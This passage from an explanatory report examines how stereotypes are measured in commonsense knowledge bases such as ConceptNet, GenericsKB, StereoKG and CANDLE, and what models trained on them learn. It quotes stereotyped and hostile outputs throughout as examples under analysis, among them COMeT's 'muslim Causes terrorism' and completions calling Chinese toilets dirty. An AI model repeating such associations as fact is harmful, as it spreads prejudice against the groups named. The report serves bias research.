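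A weakness of the test is that GenericsKB's sentences come mostly from American university websites, so a model that answered "the United States" may have been guessing where the sentence was written. In another test, the researchers asked whether such statements were true in a particular country. GPT-4 accepted 87% of them for the United States and 87% or 88% for each of the other countries, so it evidently did not think they were true only in the United States.

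Newer models still have an American default in a different kind of test. Eriksson and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how acceptable people would find 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, first in each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. In three of the models, the estimates with no society named were closest to those for the United States, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close.

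The default was the models' portrayal of the United States, which differed from Americans' survey answers. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their survey answers matched the default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

Naming a country only partly corrects this. The models' estimates of the differences between societies were on average less than half the real size, and they often misjudged which societies were stricter. Prompts in local languages helped a little. The models were also less accurate for poorer countries, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were. A builder who asks a model for assertions about Kenya may therefore get some that attribute the model's default to Kenya, and raters who don't know Kenya would find them plausible.

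## How stereotyped content is measured

A stereotype has to be widely shared, so an entry's wording isn't enough to show that it is one. Researchers who audit knowledge bases therefore count something simpler, such as entries that sound hostile, offend people, or appear on a list of known stereotypes. The results depend heavily on which of these they count. In StereoKG, a classifier marked 49% of the entries on French people as negative, while at least one of three raters objected to 18% of a sample of entries on five countries, including France.

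### The audit of ConceptNet and GenericsKB

For their 2021 audit, Mehrabi and colleagues searched ConceptNet 5.7 and the "Best" subset of GenericsKB for 329 words that name or relate to a group. They took 321 of the words from StereoSet, a set of stereotypes for testing language models, and added a few that it lacked, such as "Armenian". They found more than 100,000 triples in ConceptNet and about 30,000 sentences in GenericsKB.

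They turned each triple into a sentence, so that (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) became "lawyer is related to dishonest". They then masked the group's name, because classifiers can pick up prejudices from the text they learn from and may mark a sentence as negative merely because it mentions Muslims. Deshpande and colleagues found that their classifier rated StereoKG entries on atheists more negatively because of the word "atheists".

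Two programs then labelled each masked sentence as positive, negative or neutral. VADER uses fixed rules to measure sentiment, the general tone of a text. The other program, a classifier, measures regard, which is whether a text shows a group in a good, bad or neutral light. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced regard in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* and trained the classifier on text they had labelled by hand.

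A sentence's sentiment can differ from its regard for the people it describes. "The lawyer was delighted to have cheated a widow" contains a cheerful word but makes the lawyer look bad. "Nurses comfort dying patients" mentions death but reflects well on nurses.

### Calculating overgeneralisation and disparity

The overgeneralisation score is the percentage of statements about a group that a classifier labels negative (O⁻) or positive (O⁺). For a group t with n(t) statements:

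- O⁻(t) = 100 × number of negative statements about t ÷ n(t)
- O⁺(t) = 100 × number of positive statements about t ÷ n(t)

Mehrabi and colleagues call negative statements prejudice and positive ones favouritism. Disparity is the variance of a figure across groups, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. They calculated it for the number of statements and for each overgeneralisation score:

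- disparity in coverage = average of (n(t) − mean of n)²
- disparity in overgeneralisation = average of (O(t) − mean of O)²

This invented collection has 18 statements about three occupations:

| Group | Statements | Positive | Negative | O⁺ | O⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Nurses | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Plumbers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 6 | | | 10 | 10 |
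| Variance | 8.7 | | | 66.7 | 200 |

For O⁻, the differences from the mean of 10 are 20, −10 and −10. Their squares sum to 600, and dividing by three gives 200.

The scores are unstable for groups with few statements. One more insult would raise the plumbers' O⁻ from 0 to 25, but the lawyers' only from 30 to 36. Disparity also doesn't measure how hostile a collection is. If 90% of the statements about every group were insults, the disparity in O⁻ would still be zero.

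### What the audit found

GenericsKB had about ten times ConceptNet's share of polarised statements, meaning those that a classifier labelled positive or negative:

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Polarised, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Highest positive sentiment for any group | 30% | 80% |
| Highest negative regard for any group | 17% | 100% |
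| Variance of negative regard | 8.74 | 238 |
| Variance of number of statements | 141,538 | 238,277 |

Part of the gap is probably because a ConceptNet triple has only a few words, and many triples just link related terms, while a GenericsKB sentence has more room for a positive or negative word. The figure of 100% may also come from a group with only a few sentences.

The standard deviation of negative regard (the square root of its variance) is about 3 percentage points in ConceptNet and 15 in GenericsKB. For the number of statements, the standard deviation is about 376 in ConceptNet and 488 in GenericsKB. The average group has about 300 triples in ConceptNet but only about 90 sentences in GenericsKB, so GenericsKB's coverage is much more uneven for its size. Its largest group has around 6,000 sentences, about a fifth of the total.

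Among professions, "CEO" and "teacher" had high positive scores, "politician" had a high negative score, and "psychologist" had both. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge graphs, adds that the audit found nurses and physicians favoured, and performing artists and prisoners disfavoured. Among religious terms, "muslim" had a high share of negative sentiment, "sharia" scored badly in both collections, and "christian" attracted both praise and insults. Among origins, "british" had high positive and negative scores.

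ConceptNet's triples about professions were the most likely to be polarised. Measured by sentiment, an average of 9.2% were polarised, compared with 4.4% for religions and 2.3% for origins. The corresponding figures for regard can't all be right, because they show at most 0.1 percentage points more neutral triples than sentiment does in any category, but 1.1 points more overall.

### How often the labels are right

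To check the classifiers, Mehrabi and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 1,000 entries from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB as favouritism, prejudice or neutral. Three workers rated each entry. The researchers also tried a simple list of loaded words as a comparison. These are the results for prejudice:

| Collection | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
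| ConceptNet | Regard | 0.342 | 0.698 |
| ConceptNet | Sentiment | 0.531 | 0.264 |
| ConceptNet | Word list | 0.470 | 0.105 |
| GenericsKB | Regard | 0.333 | 0.809 |
| GenericsKB | Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.432 |
| GenericsKB | Word list | 0.539 | 0.276 |

Precision is the share of flagged entries that people also considered prejudiced. Recall is the share of prejudiced entries that the method flagged. If the regard classifier flags 100 ConceptNet triples as prejudiced, the workers would consider about 34 of them prejudiced. Those 34 are about 70% of the prejudiced triples, so there are about 49 in total, and the classifier misses about 15.

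The regard classifier therefore suits someone who will read every flagged entry and wants to miss as little prejudice as possible. The sentiment classifier wrongly flags fewer entries but misses almost three quarters of the prejudice in ConceptNet. These errors matter for the rest of the 2021 study because Mehrabi and colleagues used the same classifiers to test models and filter ConceptNet.

The true recall may be lower. The researchers chose the entries at random but made sure the sample included plenty of favouritism, prejudice and neutral entries. Nobody had rated the entries yet, so the researchers presumably used the classifiers' labels to do this. About 97% of ConceptNet's triples have a neutral regard label, and a balanced sample would contain few of them, so it would have little chance of including prejudice that the classifier missed. If 1% of these triples were really prejudiced,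 the classifier would have missed about 1,000, and its recall would be at most 55%.

On GenericsKB, the regard classifier behind the figure of 38.6% polarised sentences matched people's labels only 60.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% for sentiment. On ConceptNet, the match was 75.4% for regard and 83.1% for sentiment. Mehrabi and colleagues considered this reasonable agreement but acknowledged that the labels were noisy.

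People also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.38 can reflect very different rates of agreement. If the workers used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and two workers would have chosen the same label about 59% of the time. If they labeled 90% of entries neutral and the rest prejudiced, chance agreement would be 82%, and they would have agreed about 89% of the time.

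Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement can differ widely. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of replies to hate speech, raters gave exactly the same score for correctness between 62% and 97% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa fell below zero in several cases because nearly every reply got the same score. Such uniform scores are less likely to explain the ConceptNet figure, because Mehrabi and colleagues had tried to include all three kinds of entry.

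### Fair criticism and harmless-sounding stereotypes

Even a perfect measure of regard would not measure stereotypes, because many negative statements are fair, such as that prisoners have committed crimes. In the audit, the negative associations for "female" include both "weaker sex", which is a stereotype, and "cervical cancer", which is a disease. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *SeeGULL* that text may associate women with both breast cancer and nursing, but that only the association with nursing is a common stereotype.

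The result for "british" is especially doubtful. Its negative associations include "actual bodily harm", "accident and emergency", "backpedalling" and "bedevilled". The first is an offence in English law, the second is a hospital department, and the other two are British spellings. ConceptNet probably contains these links because dictionaries mark the terms as British, not because people stereotype the British in these ways.

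Other stereotypes sound neutral or even flattering. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain which associations in stories by language models reinforced harmful stereotypes. The raters judged the association of Jewish people with financial professions harmful. "Jews work in finance" contains no hostile word, so a sentiment classifier would probably label it neutral.

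Masking makes such cases harder to detect. When the group's name is hidden, a sentence about Jews working in finance looks the same as one about accountants. Masking keeps the classifier's biases about groups from affecting its results, but it also removes the information that makes the sentence a stereotype.

A single scale from negative to positive is also too simple for many stereotypes. Psychologists often describe stereotypes by warmth and competence, and a group may score high on one and low on the other. A classifier limited to one label might label "friendly but incompetent" as neutral. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) tested six language models on 34 regional identities. Regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence in all six models, and the pattern was statistically significant in five.

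It is also unclear what score a fair collection should have. Mehrabi and colleagues write that an ideal set of sentences would show neither favouritism nor prejudice towards a group. By that standard, even "firefighters save lives" is a flaw, because it favours firefighters. Kraft and Usbeck reviewed 18 papers on bias in knowledge graphs and found that many measures came with little validation or guidance, which made it hard to tell weak bias from random variation. The audit did at least compare its labels with labels given by people.

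### Word associations and human ratings in StereoKG

Deshpande and colleagues looked for the words that set each of their ten groups apart. They began with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word w occurs with a group e than it would by chance:

PMI(e, w) = log [p(e, w) ÷ (p(e) × p(w))]

Suppose that 10% of all the words in the collection occur in entries about French people, but 80% of the uses of "elitist" do. The word is then eight times as common with the French as chance would predict, and its PMI is log 8. PMI tends to be high for rare words that occur with only one group, so the researchers adjusted it:

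α(e, w) = f(e, w) × [PMI(e, w) − sum of PMI(e′, w) over the other groups e′]

Here f(e, w) is the frequency of word w among the words that occur with group e. The subtraction lowers the score of a word that also occurs with other groups.

In StereoKG, "elitist", "vulgar" and "croissants" all have a score of exactly 5.09 for the French. The score measures how particular a word is to a group, but not whether the word is insulting. The identical scores suggest that the three words occurred equally often, perhaps only a few times each, since StereoKG has just 138 entries on French people.

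The researchers also ran a sentiment classifier on the entries after replacing each group's name with "religion" or "nation". The share of negative entries was highest for atheists among the religious groups (51.0%) and for the French among the nationalities (49.3%). Germans had the lowest share of negative entries (21.0%) and the highest share of positive ones (9.5%). Most entries on Chinese people were neutral, and many of these were about food.

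Some of these comparisons are based on very few entries. Deshpande and colleagues describe Jews as the most positively evaluated religious group, with 4.7% positive entries, and Hindus as the least, with 2.9%. StereoKG has only 43 entries on Jews and 102 on Hindus, so these percentages represent two positive entries for Jews and three for Hindus. With so few positive entries, the order could easily have been reversed.

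Half of the 100 entries that Deshpande and colleagues' three student raters judged came from clusters of similar posts, and half from single posts:

| Question | Scale | Single posts | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it make sense? | 0–2 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Is it grammatically complete? | 0–2 | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| Is it a stereotype or cultural knowledge? | 0–2 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Do you believe it? | 0–4 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
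| Above 1 on the first three questions | | 44.0% | 59.2% |

Clusters did better on every question, but about four in ten of their entries still failed at least one of the first three tests. The low scores for belief are unsurprising, since the collection was meant to contain stereotypes.

The three students were fairly consistent with themselves, repeating 79%, 95% and 100% of their answers when ten entries appeared twice. They agreed with one another 59% of the time on what counted as a stereotype or cultural knowledge, but this figure isn't corrected for chance. If they used the three options equally often, 59% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.38, the same as the kappa for ConceptNet.

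### How many entries people find offensive

To compare CANDLE with earlier collections, Nguyen and colleagues asked raters whether each assertion was inappropriate or offensive. They drew 100 random assertions from each collection, all about the United States, China, India, Germany or France. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each one, and it counted as offensive if at least one of them objected. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for a sample of 100:

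| Collection | Offensive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | 18% | 11% to 27% |
| Quasimodo | 13% | 7% to 21% |
| 225 crowdsourced assertions on US and Indian rituals | 2% | 0.2% to 7% |
| CANDLE | 1% | 0.03% to 5% |

These figures are from the paper's table, because its text swaps the first two. The difference between StereoKG and Quasimodo could be due to chance anyway. CANDLE's advantage over both is too large to be chance, but a single offensive assertion in 100 is a weak basis for an exact rate.

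A larger test gave the same figure. The researchers sampled 500 assertions about 196 countries from CANDLE and 500 written by GPT-3, and raters found 1% of each set offensive. The confidence interval for each is about 0.3% to 2.3%. CANDLE has 28,711 clusters about countries, so between 90 and 670 of them would probably offend at least one rater in three.

Counting an assertion as offensive when a single rater objects makes sense, since an Indian rater may notice an insult to Indians that two Americans miss. But one careless or unusually sensitive rater can then raise the percentage. Nguyen and colleagues give no figure for agreement on offensiveness. Kappa was only about 0.25 for the raters' judgments of whether assertions were plausible or distinctive.

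Since most Mechanical Turk workers are American or Indian, the raters may not recognise an insult to Albanians or Cameroonians. The measured rates for five famous countries and for all 196 might therefore match even though the true rates differ.

Neither test covered religions or occupations. This omission could matter a lot for StereoKG, whose entries on religious groups tended to be more negative than those on nationalities. It could also matter for CANDLE, because most of its sentences about occupations fall outside harmless topics such as food or clothing. Nguyen and colleagues warn against using CANDLE in applications without further thorough review.

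Evidence is more limited for collections written by language models. For the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, Tonga and colleagues had two native speakers check 30 assertions about weddings and death for stereotypes. The majority of assertions passed in most of the four countries and their languages, but a large minority may still have failed. The researchers recommend larger audits on more topics.

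### Lists of known stereotypes

Another method is to search a knowledge base for group-trait pairs that people have already identified as stereotypes. This can catch neutral-sounding stereotypes that a sentiment classifier would miss. Mehrabi and colleagues used StereoSet's list of groups but did not search for its stereotypes.

Older lists of stereotypes cover few nations. Jha and colleagues count 1,366 stereotypes about 36 national groups in StereoSet, and 148 about 46 groups in CrowS-Pairs, a similar set. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) also argues that such sets often contain poor-quality or overly specific stereotypes.

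SeeGULL is much larger, with 7,750 stereotypes about 179 groups. To build it, Jha and colleagues gave three language models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, pairs of known stereotypes as examples and asked for more. This produced 80,977 candidates, including some about US and Indian states. To find likely stereotypes among them, the researchers ranked the candidates with a formula that favours traits a model links to one country and seldom to others. CANDLE's distinctiveness score, which is used to find interesting cultural facts, works in much the same way.

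Three people from the same part of the world as the group then judged whether each of the top candidates was a common opinion in society, regardless of whether they held it themselves. The 7,750 pairs are those that at least one of the three recognised as a stereotype. All three recognised only 1,171 of them, so an audit's results would depend heavily on which version of the list it used.

People inside and outside a region also know different stereotypes. Jha and colleagues put some pairs to a second group of annotators, who identified with the region but lived in North America:

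| Pair | Recognised by annotators in the region | Recognised by annotators in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colombian, poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Indian, smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japanese, greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

SeeGULL also includes ratings of how offensive each trait would be in a sentence such as "Most Australians are lazy", from −1 ("not offensive") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). "Gangsters" scored 4, "dishonest" 1.3 and "patriotic" −1. The raters, all in North America, judged the trait without a particular group in mind, so the score misses any offence that depends on the group. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that "hardworking" isn't offensive by itself but becomes a problem when people use it to rank Asians against other groups.

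Searching for these pairs would also be unreliable. A program that looks for "Italian" and "gangsters" will miss "Italians run the mafia" but find "Italians are tired of being called gangsters". Single words too easily match text that isn't a stereotype. *SoS* (2026), a study of image generators, kept only the SeeGULL traits that were one word long and could be shown in a picture. The 22 terms left for Chinese include "dirty" and "untidy", but also "red", "rice" and "tea". A search using that list would count CANDLE's entry about red wedding dresses as a stereotype.

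A list of stereotypes can't show that a collection is free of them, because the list contains only those that somebody thought to include. SeeGULL, for example, is in English, does not cover religions or occupations, and depends on the examples its makers chose. They say researchers should not use it to prove a lack of bias.

### Language models as judges

Since 2025, researchers have often used a language model to judge whether a text contains a stereotype. A model can assess the group and the context together, which VADER can't, and it needs no list. These studies have mostly applied the method to other models' answers and stories, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it would work on a knowledge base.

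The models agree with people fairly well. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested two of them on gender stereotypes in 100 stories, and they matched the majority of four human annotators 78% and 80% of the time. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as its judge. On 150 responses, the model agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. When it judged 200 responses a second time, it gave the same answer about stereotypes for 94% of them.

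Le Jeune and colleagues had 23 language models and 247 people in Britain rate how far 1,580 associations reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the people's. Compared with the people, the models underrated the harm of associations involving religion, immigration status, education and income, and slightly overrated it for gender. The gaps were small, at most about 0.3 points, but they appeared across models from different companies. A language model used to judge a knowledge base might therefore underrate the harm of its entries on religions.

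The human ratings are not a neutral standard, because about 90% of the raters were white and all were British. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country to reduce disagreement, but they accept that British raters may not recognise stereotypes that are common elsewhere.

The way researchers test a judge model can also make it look better than it is. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), two annotators scored 300 pieces of model reasoning for warmth and competence. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge after comparing candidates only on the items where both annotators agreed. Those items have a clear right answer, but the comparison leaves out the difficult ones, and many of the entries that matter in a knowledge base would be difficult.

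Models also have trouble classifying statements that contradict a stereotype. In one error listed in *StereoDetect* (2025), a model labelled "Politicians are polite" neutral, while the dataset labelled it "anti-stereotype". An audit of overgeneralisation should probably count such a sentence, since it ascribes a trait to all politicians.

A model judge did much better on the related task of detecting hate speech than the regard classifier had on its own task. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.918. However, over 40% of the texts in that test were hateful, and precision falls when hateful or prejudiced texts are rarer. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 triples are prejudiced, and that a judge catches 92% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 920 prejudiced triples and 1,980 unprejudiced ones, for a precision of 32%, slightly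 worse than the regard classifier's.

A judge that could also tell accurate claims about a country from false ones would be useful, but current evidence is discouraging. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared a model's simulated answers with those in the European Social Survey. The model could rank countries but understated the differences between them. Its answers might have reflected survey results, online discussion or national stereotypes, and the comparison couldn't show which. A model that judged "Germans are disciplined" to be accurate might likewise be repeating the stereotype.

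## What models learn when trained on these assertions

Training on a knowledge base adjusts a model's parameters rather than copying in each entry. This makes the model more likely to produce text like the entries, including statements about groups they never mention. Its output can therefore be either more hostile or less hostile than its training material. Most tests of this used models from 2018 to 2020, which were much smaller than current ones, so the results are best treated as historical evidence.

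### How COMeT completes a triple

COMeT is a version of GPT, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, with further training on about 100,000 ConceptNet triples. Each triple was written out as subject, relation and object, and COMeT learned to supply the object. Given "dog" and HasA, for example, it should produce something like "tail". COMeT was meant to fill gaps in ConceptNet, so it had to work for combinations of subject and relation that ConceptNet lacks.

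As a result, COMeT always gives an answer. Being Mexican doesn't cause anything in particular, so few sensible people would try to complete the prompt "Mexican" and Causes, but the program returns a list of objects. Like a "why" question, the prompt implies that an answer exists.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested COMeT with the 329 words from their audit. They combined each word with all 34 relations and kept the ten most likely objects for each pair, which gave about 112,000 statements. They then labelled the statements as they had in the audit.

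On average, about 25% of the statements about religions had negative regard. The output included (mexican, Causes, poverty), (muslim, Causes, terrorism), (policeman, Causes, death), (economist, HasProperty, sexist) and a triple that associates Filipinos with a terrorist act.

Crowd workers also rated about 1,000 of the model's output triples with the relations CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty, and judged 44% of them favourable or prejudiced. For triples about religions, the figure was 56.5%. The workers accepted only 56% of all the rated triples as valid common sense, and only 41% of those about nationalities and other origins. Some of the hostile output may therefore be errors by a weak model, but that explanation is unlikely to reassure someone who reads "Mexicans cause poverty".

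### A story generator with the same training material

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested CommonsenseStoryGen, a program that continues a one-sentence prompt with a short story. Its makers further trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on sentences made from ConceptNet and from ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events.

The researchers wrote 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about XYZ", and filled in the names of groups and places. From the resulting prompts, about 3,000 in all, the model generated 12,000 sentences. The share of sentences with negative sentiment ranged from 0% for some religious terms to 60% for others. In one generated story about Hindus, the narrator tries to persuade people that Hinduism is wrong and ends up fighting with a friend. Another story describes people from Germany as very skilled.

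These percentages are rougher than COMeT's, because 12,000 sentences come to only about 36 per group. The sentences in a story also share a mood, so one gloomy story adds several negative sentences. Many of the templates are about what people think of a group, which invites opinions, and stories usually need some kind of trouble. The researchers reported no results for plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, so this test can't show whether the extra training made the stories more or less hostile, or had no effect.

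### Whether ConceptNet was the cause

COMeT's output was far more polarised than ConceptNet itself. The table shows the average share of statements with positive or negative sentiment:

| Groups | ConceptNet | COMeT |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | 2.3% | 35.5% |
| Religions | 4.4% | 41.4% |
| Professions | 9.2% | 38.4% |
| All groups | 5.1% | 37.4% |

Training COMeT on ConceptNet probably did more than amplify ConceptNet's prejudices about sevenfold. The most polarised category is professions in ConceptNet but religions in COMeT, and amplification alone would probably have left professions the most polarised.

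There are several other possible causes. The original GPT had already learned from thousands of self-published books, and novels contain many villains and national clichés. COMeT's further training used only about 100,000 triples on all subjects, whereas the audit examined a different set of more than 100,000 triples that mention groups. The two sets partly overlap, but the left-hand column of the table doesn't describe COMeT's training data.

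The prompts also differed from ConceptNet's triples in their mix of relations. ConceptNet's triples use the relations its contributors and dictionaries supplied, and many only link related terms. The test used every relation equally often, including Causes and HasProperty, which elicit judgments about a group. COMeT also had to give ten answers each time, even when the tenth was poor.

Classifier errors make the figures in the table somewhat uncertain, especially for COMeT. In one sample, the automatic sentiment labels matched people's labels for 83% of the ConceptNet triples but only 59% of the COMeT triples. However, crowd workers also rated much of COMeT's output as polarised.

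Differences in how the averages are calculated explain very little of the gap of more than 30 points between ConceptNet and COMeT. COMeT produced 340 statements about every group, while ConceptNet's coverage is very uneven, so an average over all its triples mostly reflects the groups with the most triples. But weighting every group equally only raises ConceptNet's share of polarised triples from 4.5% to 5.1%.

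To separate these causes, a researcher would have to start several times from the same copy of GPT, change only the triples, and give each version the same prompts:

| Version | Training triples | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only animals, plants and objects | What GPT already associates with groups once it can complete triples |
| B | The same, with some replaced by ConceptNet's triples about groups | What those triples add |
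| C | As B, but with the groups' names shuffled | Whether the model learns a claim about whichever group the triple names |

Version A is necessary because plain GPT can't complete triples reliably. If version A already linked Muslims with terrorism, ConceptNet's entries about Muslims couldn't be the source, because A wasn't trained on them. If version B made the link and A didn't, those entries would probably be the source. In version C, an insult to lawyers might name nurses instead. If the model then insulted nurses, it would almost certainly have learned to do so from the triples. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs on identical data can give different results.

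In the 2021 study, retraining COMeT without the triples that the classifiers had flagged made its output only slightly more neutral. This suggests that most of the slant came from elsewhere, but the classifiers also missed a good deal of prejudice, which stayed in the training data.

In *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, Kraft and Soulier (2024) describe a later experiment in which Melotte and colleagues trained GPT-2 and two versions of Google's T5 to complete triples from either ConceptNet or a commonsense subset of Wikidata. When trained on ConceptNet, the smaller T5 described Colombians, Afghans and Indians more negatively than average, and teachers, doctors and professors more positively. Bias increased with the size of the graph. Since the models were otherwise the same, this is some evidence that the graph affects bias, but larger graphs usually also have different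 contents, so size alone may not explain the increase.

### Training a model on StereoKG

Deshpande and colleagues compared models before and after training on StereoKG, which is a better design for finding causes, but they mainly wanted to know whether the training was useful. They started with a general version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that fills in missing words, and a version that had received extra training on tweets. They then trained each on either 4,895 of the original posts or sentences made from StereoKG's triples.

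For the first test, Deshpande and colleagues took 100 sentences made from StereoKG and hid a word in each that required knowledge of a culture or a stereotype. A model passed if the hidden word was among its five best guesses:

| Training | General RoBERTa | Twitter RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None on StereoKG | 37% | 37% |
| Original posts | 48% | 49% |
| Sentences from triples | 45% | 41% |

What the researchers call cultural awareness is closer to recall, because the test sentences came from the collection that the models had just trained on. The test also gives the same credit for prejudice as for knowledge. For "Chinese toilets are ____", the expected answer was "dirty", and the Twitter model trained on triples produced "disgusting", "awful" and a swear word. The Twitter model trained on posts completed another sentence to say that Muslims compare apostasy to treason, sin or genocide.

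The Twitter model gave some hostile completions before any training on StereoKG, filling the blank in "Atheists unilaterally support ____" with "fascism", "abortion" and "terrorism". After training, some completions became kinder, such as "beautiful" for Jewish women where the hidden word was "strong". Deshpande and colleagues didn't count hostile completions before and after, so the examples can't show whether the training made the models more prejudiced overall.

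They also tested whether StereoKG helped the models to detect hate speech, which often relies on stereotypes that a reader has to recognise. On the full test sets, from Twitter and from a white supremacist forum, it made hardly any difference. The researchers then looked only at items containing a stereotype or cultural knowledge about one of their ten groups, but found just 9 from Twitter and 33 from the forum. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives hateful and neutral posts equal weight:

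| Model | Twitter (9 items) | Forum (33 items) |
|---|---|---|
| General RoBERTa | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| with original posts | 67.9 | 72.7 |
| with sentences from triples | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Twitter RoBERTa | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| with original posts | 73.4 | 77.0 |
| with sentences from triples | 73.8 | 75.6 |

The gains on Twitter are between 0.9 and 2.8 points, but the test set has only nine items, so each item is worth 11 points of accuracy. Averaging each score over ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test items. On the larger set from the forum, all four models trained on StereoKG did slightly or clearly worse. Deshpande and colleagues say a larger test set is needed to confirm the benefit. These results give little reason to accept the risk of training a model on insults.

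### The same model with and without Wikidata

Developers sometimes add an encyclopedic knowledge graph to a language model because they expect curated facts to make it more reliable. Kraft and Soulier checked whether this also makes the model less biased. They compared RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it that incorporate Wikidata, on three common stereotype tests.

SEAT measures how strongly a model's representations of sentences link groups with attributes. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. StereoSet's score combines a similar preference with the ability to avoid nonsensical answers. These are the results for religion:

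| Test | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 0.127 | 0.890 | 0.332 | 0 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 60.0 | 50.5 | 58.1 | 50 |
| StereoSet | 62.9 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 100 |

Adding Wikidata made KEPLER's religious bias seven times as strong as measured by SEAT, but removed nearly all of it as measured by CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs on religion, so the improvement amounts to ten pairs. SEAT tests a few chosen associations, which may not match those in other tests. A developer could defend either conclusion by reporting only one test.

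The results for other groups were also mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, the score for nationality was 47.8 for both RoBERTa and KEPLER and 44.0 for CoLAKE. For occupation and social class together, the preference for stereotypes was 62.0 for RoBERTa, 66.7 for CoLAKE and 60.2 for KEPLER. The three models' averages over all categories were within half a point of one another. Kraft and Soulier reasonably conclude that adding knowledge doesn't solve the problem of bias, but the results don't show that it makes bias worse either.

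*On Knowledge in AI* (Kraft, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, traces the expectation to a belief among engineers that knowledge is neutral and independent of the people who produce it. The content of Wikidata, like that of ConceptNet, depends heavily on who contributes.

### Stereotypes from facts about individuals

Some models learn only from a graph, so any stereotype they pick up must come from it, whereas a language model may have learned the stereotype in earlier training. One such model, a graph embedding, represents each person, place, occupation and relation in the graph as a list of numbers, called a vector. Programs use these vectors to predict missing facts or to judge whether a new fact is plausible.

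TransE, one of the simplest methods, learns vectors such that a person's vector plus the vector for "has occupation" is close to the vector for that person's occupation. The vectors start out random. Training repeatedly compares a true triple with altered ones, such as one that gives the person the wrong occupation, and adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher. The triples contain only facts about named people, not general statements such as "Muslims are terrorists", but TransE can still learn a link between a religion and an occupation from them.

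Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, looked for such links in Wikidata and Freebase, another encyclopedic graph. They first compared Barack Obama's scores for each occupation with Michelle Obama's, but the result depended too much on those two people. The comparison placed "military commander" among the 20 most female occupations, although Wikidata listed 1,077 male commanders and no women.

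They therefore took each person's vector and moved it slightly, so that the model rated the person as more likely to be, say, Catholic and less likely to be Muslim. Then they checked how the scores for each occupation changed. In TransE, the calculation is short:

- score = (person + relation) · occupation
- shift = 0.01 × (Catholicism − Islam)
- change in score = shift · occupation

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two vectors and adding the results. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with Catholicism at (4, 1), Islam at (1, 3) and "editor" at (2, 1). The shift is 0.01 × (3, −2), and the score for "editor" changes by 0.01 × (3 × 2 − 2 × 1) = 0.04. In this example, making a person more Catholic increases their predicted likelihood of being an editor. The person's own vector cancels out, so in TransE the change is the same for everyone, unlike in the comparison of the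 Obamas.

These are some of the results for Wikidata, where the real vectors have 200 numbers:

| Shift towards | Shift away from | Occupation | Change | People with that occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Islam | Editor | 0.261 | 117 Catholics, 18 Muslims |
| Islam | Catholicism | Model | 0.088 | 240 Muslims, 37 Catholics |
| Islam | Catholicism | Terrorist | 0.066 | 37 Muslims, 1 Catholic |
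| Jewish | African American | Publisher | 0.122 | 16 Jewish, 18 African American |
| American | British | Real estate developer | 0.097 | 28 Americans, no Britons |
| Male | Female | Banker | 0.121 | 6,664 men, 280 women |

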